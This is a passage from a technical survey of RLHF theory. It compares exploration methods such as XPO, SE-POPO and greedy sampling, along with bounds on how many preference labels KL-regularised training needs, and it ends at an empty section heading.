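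The experiments by Wolf and colleagues come closer to that test. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy with continuing from the latest policy or from an interpolation between policies. The KL penalty applied to whichever policy the round started from. Restarting was the most robust choice, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Runs that continued from earlier policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models improved, but some remained after four rounds under every method. For most methods, the gains diminished after the third round. These runs used small models and a KL coefficient of only 0.0001. A stronger penalty might have changed the ranking.

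## Adding exploration when good responses are rare at the start

Resampling from the current policy improves coverage only once a batch contains some good responses. When the starting policy almost never produces them, the algorithm needs an incentive to explore other responses.

### Why Online DPO can stall

Xie and colleagues prove their lower bound for Online DPO using an example with one prompt and two responses. The common response has reward 1/2, and the rare one has reward 1. The reference policy generates the rare response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The policy class contains only the reference policy and the best policy under J_β. In each round, Online DPO draws both responses from its current policy, collects a label and refits the policy to all the labels so far.

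When both responses in every pair are the common one, the two implicit rewards in the DPO loss cancel, and both policies fit the labels equally well. In the proof, the learner keeps the reference policy when there is a tie, as it would under gradient descent, because the gradient is zero. The probability that none of T pairs contains the rare response is (1 − ε)^(2T), which is still about 36% after ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds.

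At β = 0.05, the reference policy produces the rare response 8% of the time and the stall lasts 6 rounds. At β = 0.01, the probability is about 1 in 270,000 and the stall lasts 134,000 rounds. The proposition applies to β below about 0.087 and guarantees a loss in J_β of at least 1/8 throughout the stall. The actual loss is 0.33 at β = 0.05 and 0.375 at β = 0.01.

The exponential comes from the objective itself. Raising a response's probability from ε to 1 adds β log(1/ε) to the KL penalty, which is 1/8 here, and increases the reward by about 1/2. When β is small, the best policy can therefore favour responses that the reference policy hardly ever produces, and finding one by chance takes about 1/ε samples. Once β is as large as R_max, the best policy raises no response's probability by more than a factor of e, and this difficulty disappears.

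During the stall, every label compares a response with an identical copy. A developer could skip those pairs and wait until both responses had appeared, and a few hundred labels would then show which is better. But the model would still have to generate about 134,000 pairs on average before the rare response appeared. So the number of labels needed can be very different from the number of responses generated.

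### XPO's exploration term

XPO makes two changes to Online DPO. Only one response in each pair comes from the current policy, while the other, ỹ, comes from the reference policy. The update then minimises

(DPO loss summed over all comparisons so far) + α × (sum of log π(ỹ|x) over all reference responses so far),

where α > 0 sets the strength of exploration. The added term lowers the probability of what the reference policy usually writes, and so moves probability to other responses.

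This is a form of optimism, the rule of acting on the most favourable view that the data allow. Suppose π is the best policy for some reward r̂. Then

β log π(ỹ|x) = r̂(x,ỹ) − V̂(x) + β log π_ref(ỹ|x),

where V̂(x) is the highest value of J_β that any policy could reach on that prompt if r̂ were the true reward. Lowering log π on reference responses raises V̂ relative to their average reward. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore picks the one whose implicit reward promises the largest improvement on the reference policy. If the promise is true, the new policy is good. If it is false, the policy will sample responses whose labels expose the error.

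In the president example at β = 0.2, suppose two candidate policies write the right name 1% and 60% of the time. After one comparison of the wrong name with itself, the two have the same DPO loss. The added term favours the 60% policy, so the next pair has a 60% chance of containing both names. If annotators had no preference between the names, the labels would favour the 1% policy, but they would outweigh the added term only if α were below about 0.08.

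The reference response gives the policy's own response something to be compared with. When a policy is nearly certain of one response, two samples from it are usually identical, so their labels can't show whether that response is good. At β = 0.1, the optimistic policy writes the right name more than 99% of the time, and fewer than 1% of pairs drawn from it alone contain both names. Replacing one response in each pair with a reference response raises that share to about 99%. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration at small β, even when the reference policy has good coverage.

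### The theorem and its proof

Given single-target realizability, bounded log-ratios, a suitable α and one comparison per round, the best of the policies from all the rounds satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

suboptimality ≲ (V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √( C_cov log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T ).

Suboptimality includes the KL penalty, and the developer picks the best policy with validation data. Coverability is

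C_cov = the minimum over μ of the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where μ can be any sampling distribution and the largest value is over policies in Π, prompts and responses. For a single prompt, this minimum equals the sum, over responses, of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives each one. Sampling in proportion to those highest probabilities attains it, and no other distribution does better. With the two candidates in the president example, C_cov is 0.99 + 0.60 = 1.59, while the reference policy's own coverage coefficient is 60.

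The algorithm doesn't need to find μ, which appears only in the analysis. Coverability is small only if the policy class Π is limited. If Π contained, for each of a million responses, a policy that nearly always produces it, C_cov would be about a million. Xie and colleagues also prove a more general version that replaces C_cov with a measure of how often a learner that fits the old responses can still be wrong about new ones. For rewards linear in d features, that measure is of order d regardless of the number of responses.

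The proof starts from an exact identity. For any policy π,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β E_ref[log π − log π*] + E[Δ(y) − Δ(ỹ)],

where Δ is the implicit reward of π minus the true reward, y comes from π, and ỹ comes from the reference policy. Labels can reduce the reward error E[Δ(y) − Δ(ỹ)], but they need not reduce the other term. For a learner stuck at the reference policy in the president example, the reward error is zero and β E_ref[log π − log π*] is 0.171, which is the entire loss. XPO's added term estimates this quantity from samples, up to a part that does not depend on π.

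The proof has to bound the reward error on the current policy's responses using labels on earlier policies' responses. It counts a response as new until the earlier policies' probabilities of writing it add up to C_cov × μ(y|x). The expected number of new responses over the whole run is at most 2C_cov. For all other responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the current error in terms of the error on past data, with an extra factor of log T.

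That leaves β E_ref[log π − log π*] plus a multiple of the squared error on past data, and XPO's loss estimates this sum. The learned policy minimises the loss, so its loss is no higher than that of π*, for which both terms are zero. The maximum likelihood argument bounds the sampling error, and choosing α to balance the terms gives the theorem.

The resulting bound can be extremely loose. With R_max = V_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 300 million comparisons to choose between the two candidates in the president example, although about 100 labels on pairs containing both names would be enough. The logarithms contribute a factor of nearly 9,000.

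The theorem also assumes that training minimises the loss exactly. When log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation, the DPO loss is convex but the exploration term is concave. Their sum is generally non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum.

### Removing the exponential reward-range factor

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm, SE-POPO, to show that the exponential dependence on R_max is not intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Xie and colleagues had said that it was.

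They trace the factor to the choice of opponent. Suppose the reference policy writes responses with a reward of 0, the current policy writes responses with a reward of 5, and the best response has a reward of 6. Against a reference response, the current policy's response wins 99.3% of the time and the best response 99.8%. Against an opponent with a reward of 5, the win rates are 50% and 73%. Telling the two responses apart takes about 60 times as many labels against the reference response as against the stronger opponent.

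SE-POPO therefore divides training into about R_max intervals and replaces the opponent, called the sampler, after each one. Within an interval, one response in every pair comes from the current policy and the other from the fixed sampler. The first sampler is the reference policy, and each later sampler is an equal mixture of the policies learned in the previous interval. The exploration bonus is the policy's predicted win rate against the sampler, rather than its predicted reward as in earlier methods.

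Even when a weak sampler makes the best response hard to find, it is easy to find a response better than the sampler's. If the best response beats the sampler almost every time, a policy with nearly the same win rate beats the sampler most of the time, so its reward is higher than the sampler's by at least a constant. About R_max such improvements bring the sampler close to the best response. A lemma then converts win rates into rewards without an exponential factor. If a response's reward exceeds its opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall from the best reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate.

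SE-POPO needs on the order of d R_max⁷ log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards and ε is measured in expected reward without the KL penalty. The table compares R_max⁷ with XPO's squared range factor, taking V_max = R_max, and with κ², the squared slope factor in bounds for linear rewards.

| R_max | XPO's squared factor | κ² | R_max⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
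| 1 | 220 | 26 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.9 million | 490 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 49 billion | 23,000 | 78,000 |
| 7 | 280 trillion | 1.2 million | 820,000 |

The improvement on XPO is very large, but much of it arises because XPO's factor is loose. R_max⁷ is smaller than κ² when R_max is below about 1.8, where the exponential factor is modest anyway, or above about 6.6. At a reward gap of 6.6, the better response wins about 99.9% of comparisons, which can happen for questions with one correct answer.

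The theorem's conditions are restrictive. It assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features of the pair, which fails for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with rewards linear in features. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem by replacing d with a general complexity measure, but a user would have to bound that measure for the class at hand and check that it doesn't grow quickly with R_max. The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds in an interval. For a million rounds, β must be well below 0.001.

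### Experiments with exploration bonuses

Xie et al. and Chen et al. each trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with large batches. The table gives results after the third round. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates, and the scores in the last column come from the judge used in training.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (Xie and colleagues) | Arena-Hard (Xie and colleagues) | AlpacaEval 2 (Chen and colleagues) | Win rate on held-out prompts (Chen and colleagues) |
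|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 27.3% | 24.9 | 36.1% | 72.4% |
| XPO | 29.4% | 27.2 | 38.2% | 73.0% |
| SE-POPO | not run | not run | 40.1% | 73.3% |

XPO leads DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by about 2 points in both experiments. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points, so either result could be due to chance, though the agreement between the two experiments is mild evidence of a real gain. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the starting model scored 73.5%, DPO 72.9% and XPO 76.0%.

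These runs provide little evidence about the theorem. Xie and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy, which they warn against in their theoretical analysis. They also set α to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third, so the last round was ordinary DPO. The bonus may also favour longer text. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, responses from XPO and SE-POPO were about 4% longer than those from DPO.

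Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent with plain DPO. After three rounds, the model beat its starting version 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. The direction of this difference fits their argument about weak opponents. They report a larger difference in average reward, but the third-round rewards they print contradict their text and are probably swapped.

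### Other ways to explore

Value-incentivised preference optimisation, by Cen and co-authors (2024), adds the value of the best policy under the fitted reward to the training objective. Raising every reward by the same constant would increase that value without affecting the fit to the labels, so the method needs a fixed zero point, which XPO's reference responses provide. According to Xie and colleagues, the method's guarantee covers only linear rewards and depends exponentially on the KL coefficient, which XPO's bound avoids.

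Xie and colleagues group the iterative method of Xiong and co-authors with methods that need a starting policy with good coverage. Chen and colleagues instead count it as active exploration, but say that the exact version requires an intractable optimisation. They may be describing different variants. A practical version samples eight responses and compares the best with the worst, but this heuristic has no guarantee of its own.

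Existing labels can reduce the need to explore. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) keep XPO's loss but add a fixed number of comparisons from an existing dataset to the online ones in each round. If such a dataset already contained 100 comparisons of the right name with the wrong one, the learner in the president example would not need to search for the right name. For linear problems, Bose and colleagues prove that the combination can beat the lower bounds for purely online and purely offline training. This is possible because each of those bounds applies to a learner with only one source of data.

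A learner can also choose comparisons for the information they provide, regardless of their expected reward. In Jia's algorithm, the current policy writes one response and an "enhancer" policy writes the other, with the aim of finding pairs whose feature differences are poorly covered by past data. The algorithm then updates the policy pessimistically, by maximising the improvement over the previous policy under the least favourable reward that fits the labels. The learner can still discover good responses despite this cautious update, because the enhancer keeps collecting data on unfamiliar ones.

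Random noise can replace the search for an uncertain policy. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fit a linear reward and add Gaussian noise to its weights, with more noise in directions that past comparisons cover poorly. They optimise a policy for the noisy reward and compare its output with the previous policy's. Their regret bound implies on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons, while Jia's requires κ²d²/ε², so randomisation has the better bound only when d is less than κ. At R_max = 5, κ is about 150, so Jia's bound is better for a model with 4,096 features. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also assume a procedure that finds a near-optimal policy for any reward. For text, finding that policy may be the hardest part when good responses are rare. A second version of their algorithm collects pairs in batches and requests labels only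 for the most informative ones.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that bonuses like those in XPO and SE-POPO are hard to estimate from limited past data. Their method, DEPO, adds an uncertainty margin to the predicted reward gap inside SE-POPO's bonus. The margin is larger for feature differences that past comparisons cover poorly, and its theoretical size still grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards. The regret analysis assumes that the pairs in every round already vary in all feature directions, which is part of what exploration should achieve. To save time, the practical version computes the margin only for pairs that are already labelled. Near the reference policy, a larger margin weakens the bonus's effect on training because the sigmoid flattens, so this version may not steer the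 model towards uncertain responses.

### What the base model still limits

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that efficient learning requires the reference policy to cover the best policy. XPO's bound doesn't require this coverage, but the two results are consistent because XPO's theorem is about the number of labels, while theirs is about the number of generated responses.

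Their policies have the form π_ref exp(θ·φ/β)/Z, where φ is a vector of d features. The learner can request a sample from any policy in the class, but it sees the features only of responses it has drawn. It can then decide whether to request a numerical score, which takes the place of a comparison. Let C be the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). In the worst case with R_max = 1, the learner must either request at least one score for every eight possible responses or draw on the order of

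min( C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) ) samples.

The construction hides one good response among many. The learner can sample from the reference policy until that response appears, which takes about C draws, or search for a θ that makes it likely, which takes exponentially many attempts when d is large.

XPO avoids this bound because its theorem assumes the learner can minimise the loss exactly, without counting the resources this takes. The loss contains log π(ỹ|x), so it depends on the normalising constant Z, which cancels in the DPO loss. Z is a sum that includes the features of responses nobody has sampled.

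| Result | What the learner may do | What the result counts | Role of the reference policy's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for Online DPO (Xie and colleagues) | Label pairs from the current policy | Labels | Poor coverage can require exponentially many |
| Upper bound for XPO (Xie and colleagues) | Minimise a non-convex loss exactly | Labels | None, since coverability replaces it |
| Lower bound for any learner (Foster and colleagues) | Sample any policy, see features of sampled responses only | Generated responses | At least C, up to the two exponential caps |
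| Upper bound for SpannerSampling (Foster and colleagues) | Sample the reference policy, choose which pairs to score | Both | Generated responses grow with C, scores do not |

The sampling bound is weaker at realistic sizes than it appears. With 4,096 features, the smaller of the two exponentials peaks at about 3,000 when β = 1/16, and is only 1.2 when β = 0.01. Log-probabilities can also be read directly from a language model, which the framework does not allow for.

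Foster and colleagues' result on running time applies more directly to XPO. It assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems have no fast solution. If the conjecture holds, no algorithm that explores only with policies from a linear class can always be efficient in both the number of scores it uses and its running time, even if "efficient" allows time polynomial in e^(1/β). XPO explores this way, so no implementation of it can be efficient for every such class. Particular language models may still be easier than the worst case.

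SpannerSampling avoids the restriction by using extra computation to generate responses. It first draws many pairs from the reference policy and requests scores only for pairs whose feature differences are unlike those of the pairs already scored. The number of scored pairs stays polynomial in d, however many the model generates. It then repeatedly fits a reward and samples responses with high fitted reward, ignoring predicted differences in directions the scored pairs don't cover. It produces these samples by drawing from the reference policy and rejecting most of the draws.

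Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 10,000 scores and a trillion generated responses for d = 10, R_max = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 100. The final policy also needs on the order of C draws from the reference policy for each answer. A variant that explores token by token replaces C with the largest probability ratio for a single token. If the best policy doubles the probability of each of 30 tokens, that ratio is 2, while C is about a billion. The variant requires π* to have a simple token-by-token form, which a simple reward on whole responses does not guarantee.

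When rewards only record whether an answer is correct, C is at most 1/p for any β, where p is the base model's success rate. This is because the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which can't exceed 1/p. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, prove that if p has a positive lower limit, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples and no exploration bonus. The algorithm first samples the base model several times on each problem, eight times in their experiments, and can discard problems where every attempt fails. If p is 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, so the algorithm would discard most such problems if it used this option, even though C is at most 100.

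## Using KL regularisation to get faster rates

Most of the bounds so far are on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for a suboptimality of ε. If suboptimality includes the KL penalty and β is larger than ε, on the order of 1/(βε) comparisons can be enough. Ignoring constants, at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001 this is 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. The reduction comes from the shape of J_β near its maximum.

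### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Let Δ be the fitted reward minus the true reward r, and let π_s be the best policy for the reward r + sΔ. As s goes from 0 to 1, π_s moves smoothly from the optimal policy π* to the learned policy π̂. Raising s shifts probability towards responses with a larger Δ, so the average of Δ under π_s rises at rate Var_s(Δ)/β, where Var_s is the variance over responses from π_s.

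Since π_s maximises the objective with reward r + sΔ, a small step along the path leaves that objective unchanged to first order. J_β differs from it only by s times the average of Δ, so J_β falls at rate s Var_s(Δ)/β. Adding up the falls gives

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ s Var_s(Δ) ds ≤ (1/(2β)) × the largest Var_s(Δ) on the path.

The loss is therefore of order (squared reward error)/β, and both shrink as 1/n. Comparisons can't determine a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, but such a constant doesn't change the variance. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this bound with 1/β in place of 1/(2β) and the mean square of Δ in place of its variance.

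In the president example at β = 0.2, the true reward gap is 1 and the best policy writes the right name 60% of the time. The table shows what happens when the fitted gap is too small.

| Error in the gap | Probability of the right name | Fall in expected reward | Fall in J_β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17% | 0.43 | 0.079 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.12 | 0.0062 |
| 0.05 | 54% | 0.061 | 0.0015 |

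Halving a small error in the measured gap halves the loss in expected reward but quarters the loss in J_β. At an error of 0.1, expected reward falls by 0.124 and the KL penalty falls by 0.117, so J_β falls by only about 0.007. Measuring the gap to within 0.1 takes about 510 labels on pairs with both names. Four times as many labels halve the error, which cuts the loss in J_β to a quarter. Cutting the loss in reward to a quarter takes sixteen times as many.

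Older proofs start from an inequality of Song and colleagues, which bounds the loss by the reward error on the comparator's responses plus the reward error on the learned policy's responses. With π* as the comparator, this sum equals β[KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂)], so it is already quadratic and only about twice the true loss. In the third row of the table, it is 0.012. The slow rate comes from the next step, where the proofs bound the two averages separately by their absolute sizes. These sizes add up to 0.11 because the errors can no longer cancel.

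### Where the fast rate begins

The quadratic bound is useless when the reward error is much larger than β. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, has a lower-bound argument that covers both cases. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often, and one is better by g, but the labels can't yet show which. The safest policy keeps the probabilities equal and loses

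β log cosh(g/(2β)).

The loss from a gap g is about g²/(8β) when g is well below β, and close to g/2 when g is well above β. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.02 gives a loss of 0.0005 and a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.43. After n labels, gaps smaller than about 1/√n remain undetectable, so the unavoidable loss is of order 1/√n until n reaches about 1/β², and of order 1/(βn) after that. The two rates are equal when the loss ε is about β.

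Liu proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors when the learner knows the rewards but has to estimate how actions lead from one state to the next. With K state-action pairs and decisions that matter for about H steps, the learner needs on the order of KH³/(ε × max(ε, β)) samples, for ε below a limit that depends on H and β. Simulations with H = 40 followed both the 1/ε² and the 1/(εβ) rates, and the measured loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the loss given by the formula without its constants.

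For comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper proves a lower bound of order

min( log|𝓡|/(βε), log|𝓡|/ε² )

for β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards. No method can beat the 1/ε rate on every problem, and when β is below ε the KL penalty brings no improvement over 1/ε².

When β is large, on the other hand, there may be little to learn. If rewards span at most R_max, the reference policy is suboptimal by at most R_max²/(8β), which is 0.125 at R_max = β = 1. A guarantee for large β is informative only if it is below R_max²/(8β).

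### Two batches with good coverage

The variance in the quadratic bound is taken over responses from policies between π* and π̂, so the data must cover those policies. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 algorithm achieves this by collecting data in two batches. The learner samples the first batch from the reference policy, fits a reward to it, and computes the best policy for that reward. It then samples the second batch from this intermediate policy and fits the final reward to both batches.

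The first batch only has to bring the reward error below β on every response. Any policy on the path then gives a response at most e⁴, or about 55, times its probability under the intermediate policy, so errors on the second batch carry over at a fixed cost. Up to constants, the total number of comparisons is

e^(R_max) log(|𝓡|/δ) × ( D²/β² + 1/(βε) ).

The coverage coefficient D² is the largest possible ratio of the squared difference between two candidate rewards on a single response to the average of that squared difference over the reference policy's responses. For comparisons, the definition first removes the per-prompt constant from the reward difference. With D² = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each term in the bracket is 1,000. The older argument gives C²/ε², where C is the largest ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. With C = 10 and the same ε, this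 is a million.

Coverage now adds a separate term to the bound, and this term doesn't grow as ε shrinks. But D² compares a single response to a single prompt with an average over all prompts. If two candidates disagree on only one prompt in a million, D² is at least a million, and the first term in the bracket is at least 100 million at β = 0.1. The hard problems in the lower bound may also have a coverage coefficient as large as the number of candidates. The upper and lower bounds match only when ε is below about β/D².

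### Logarithmic regret and the eluder dimension

Regret is the sum of the policies' suboptimalities over all T rounds. If regret grows as log T, the average suboptimality is about (log T)/T, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors. If regret grows as √T, this takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage assumption by adding an exploration bonus. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, works like the one that Hong and colleagues analyse, with least squares on numerical rewards and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is proportional to U, defined by

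U(x,y)² = the maximum over candidates r₁, r₂ of (r₁(x,y) − r₂(x,y))² / (λ + S),

where S is the sum of (r₁ − r₂)² over the responses seen so far and λ is a small positive constant. U is large when two candidates agree on the past data but disagree about the new response. The eluder dimension is the largest total of min(1, U²) that any sequence of T prompts and responses can produce. For a table of K unrelated rewards, a response seen m times has U² of about 1/m. These terms add up to about log T per response, which makes the eluder dimension about K log T. For rewards linear in d features it is about d log T.

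With high probability, the bonus makes the fitted reward too high on every response, so its error Δ is never negative. Moving along the path then shifts probability towards responses with larger errors, so the average of Δ² is highest at the end, under π̂. The proof can therefore bound the error along the whole path using data from π̂, the only policy on the path that the algorithm samples from.

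With rewards between 0 and 1 and a class that contains the true reward, regret is at most of order

(1/β) × d_E × log(|𝓡|T/δ),

where d_E is the eluder dimension. Following the proof gives a constant of about 64, provided the squared bonus multiplier is 16 log(|𝓡|T/δ). The paper prints that expression as the multiplier itself, which would add another logarithm to the regret. If the class misses the true reward, the extra term ζ²/β per round from Hong and colleagues applies. XPO also optimises J_β, but its proof does not use the curvature and so gives 1/ε².

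It is easiest to see how much of this bound is necessary with a single prompt and K unrelated responses. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the following for KL-UCB with numerical rewards, leaving out smaller logarithms.

| KL coefficient | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| β above √(K/T) | (K/β) log²T | (K/β) log T |
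| β below √(K/T) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

With K = 10 and T = 100,000, the switch is at β = 0.01 ignoring logarithms, but they still matter at this size. At β = 0.1, the logarithmic upper bound is about 13,000, while the usual argument, which works at any β, gives a bound of about 3,400. The logarithmic bound is smaller only when β is above about 0.4.

### Greedy sampling

A bonus based on U is very hard to compute for a language model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that KL regularisation gives logarithmic regret without such a bonus. Each round, the learner draws one response from the best policy for the current fitted reward and the other from the reference policy, then refits the reward to all the labels.

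The proof relies on a limit that the KL penalty imposes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any candidate reward gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. Every policy the learner might use therefore covers every other, and errors on the collected data carry over to the whole path. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues state a regret bound of order e^(1/β) d_E log(|𝓡|T/δ). Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, trace the constants in that proof and find (1/β)e^(2/β) in place of e^(1/β). They then replace the eluder dimension with a logarithm, for a regret of order

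(1/β) e^(2/β) log T × log(|𝓡|T/δ).

In their argument, the reward fitted at round t has a total squared error of order log(|𝓡|T/δ) over the earlier policies. Each of those policies covers the current path up to a factor of e^(2/β), so the current squared error is at most e^(2/β) times their average squared error, which falls as 1/t. Summing 1/t over the rounds gives log T. With numerical rewards, the leading constant is 72.

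The argument would also work if the learner drew every response from the reference policy instead of sampling greedily, and the factor would then fall to e^(1/β). The theorem relies on the randomness of the reference policy and does not show any benefit from adapting the samples.

Wu and colleagues also give a bound with every constant explicit for a fixed dataset of comparisons:

n ≥ 6 e^(1 + 2/β) C log(|𝓡|/δ) / (βε),

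where C = 1 if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. The quadratic bound gives a smaller number for the same data. Each variance on the path is at most e^(1/β) times the variance under the reference policy, and combining this with the maximum likelihood bound shows that κ²e^(1/β) log(|𝓡|/δ)/(2βε) comparisons are enough, where κ is the slope factor. The table uses ε = 0.01, R_max = 1, a million candidates and δ = 0.05.

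| β | Comparisons, explicit bound from Wu and colleagues | Comparisons, quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 59,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 million | 320,000 |
| 0.2 | 3 billion | 16 million |
| 0.1 | 130 trillion | 4.8 billion |

The factor e^(1/β) is a worst case for coverage. If the reference policy gives every response to a prompt a probability of at least 1%, no probability ratio can exceed 100, whatever β is. For long text, the corresponding cap is far too high to help, so a developer would need evidence that the actual ratios are smaller.

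### Greedy sampling or a bonus?

The greedy guarantees are compatible with the Online DPO lower bound, in which a learner without a bonus stalls for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, because both bounds are exponential in 1/β. At β = 0.01, the stall lasts about 134,000 rounds, while the greedy bound contains a factor of e^200. At β = 1, that factor is 7.4 and the lower bound does not apply. Wu and colleagues' algorithm also stalls on the lower bound's example if it keeps the reference policy while candidates tie, because it then samples both responses from that policy.

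Wang and colleagues compare their greedy bound with the one for KL-UCB, and derive bounds of the same form for feedback from preference comparisons. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when e^(2/β) log T is below the eluder dimension, d_E. A third bound, of order √(d_E T log(|𝓡|T/δ)), holds for optimism at any β. The next table shows all three bounds divided by T, ignoring constants, for a million rounds, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and an eluder dimension of 1,000.

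| β | Greedy | Optimism, fast bound | Optimism, slow bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 47 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 2 million | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Greedy sampling has the best guarantee when β is above 0.47, the fast bound for optimism is best between 0.175 and 0.47, and the slow bound is best below 0.175. With 100 million rounds, the first crossover rises only slightly, to 0.50, but the second falls to 0.019. More data therefore widens the range of β where the fast bound for optimism is best, but can't make the greedy bound the best one at a small β.

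For linear rewards, log T cancels, and greedy sampling does better when e^(2/β) is less than the number of features. This requires β above 0.24 with 4,096 features, or more than 485 million features at β = 0.1.

The constants 72 and 64 are close enough to leave the first crossover almost unchanged. They also make both fast bounds in the table weaker than the reference policy's guarantee, which needs no labels. The comparison is useful for ranking the proofs, but it doesn't predict how either method will perform.

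The experiments are small. Wu and colleagues simulated problems with six responses at β = 1, where no policy gives a response more than 2.7 times its reference probability. Greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism. Wang and colleagues used numerical rewards, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and varied β from 2 down to 0.0005. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism at large and moderate β, but optimism did better when β was very small. This pattern agrees with the direction of the theory, though experiments with so few responses are weak evidence about the exponential factor.

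### Other divergences

The quadratic argument also works for some other penalties. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, replace the KL divergence with a general f-divergence, in which f is again a function of the probability ratio z. Their optimistic algorithm learns from Bradley-Terry comparisons and assumes that the class contains the true reward. Its regret is of order

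(A/β) × d_E × log(|𝓡|T/δ), where A is the largest value of 1/(z f″(z)).

The maximum is over all responses and all rewards that lie in the class or between its members. The quantity A measures how strongly a change in reward changes the log-probability of a response. It equals 1 for the KL divergence, is below 1 for the mixture of χ² and KL divergences, and can be large for the forward KL divergence, which uses f(z) = −log z. The theorem excludes total variation and the pure χ² divergence because the optimal policies under them can give a response zero probability.

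Wu and colleagues conclude that the mixture has a tighter bound than KL, and it also gave smaller losses in their simulations. But they compare the two at the same β, which, as with χPO, restrains the policy far more under the mixture. In the president example at β = 0.2, the best policy writes the right name 2.9% of the time under the mixture and 60% under KL. In the next table, β is set separately for each penalty so that the target is always 60%, and A is evaluated at that target.

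| Penalty f(z) | β | A | A/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL: z log z | 0.20 | 1 | 5 |
| Mixture: z log z + (z − 1)² | 0.0081 | 0.55 | 69 |
| Forward KL: −log z | 0.41 | 60 | 148 |

KL regularisation has the smallest factor for the same target. But each bound measures loss under its own penalty, so the last column gives only a rough comparison.

A second algorithm in the paper avoids computing a bonus. It samples more often where a small reward error would change the policy most, and its suboptimality falls as 1/T. That guarantee holds only in the limit of large T and does not specify how many rounds are needed before it applies.

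### Bounded total regret for the top-ranked response

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* proves that total regret can stay bounded no matter how long training runs. Regret here is the reward lost by always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward, although the learner still collects data with the regularised policy.

The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to a compact class and that, under every reward in the class, the best response to almost every prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The fitted reward can then rank the wrong response first only if it has a sizeable error, and the probability of such an error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

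In the president example, the right name wins 73% of comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it has not won a majority of m informative labels is at most e^(−0.107m). Summed over all m, these probabilities come to less than 10. If 2% of pairs are informative, the total expected regret is at most about 500, however many rounds are run. With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the same exponential decay reduces the number of comparisons needed to order log(1/ε).

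The paper proves by a compactness argument that the constants exist but gives no formula for them, so the result can't be used to calculate how many comparisons a real run needs. The margin assumption is also hard to justify for text. It requires a gap in reward between the best answer and every alternative the reference policy could write, but two long answers that differ by one synonym may have almost the same reward. The assumption is more plausible when a reward model picks from a short list of distinct candidates.

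### What a fast rate for J_β leaves out

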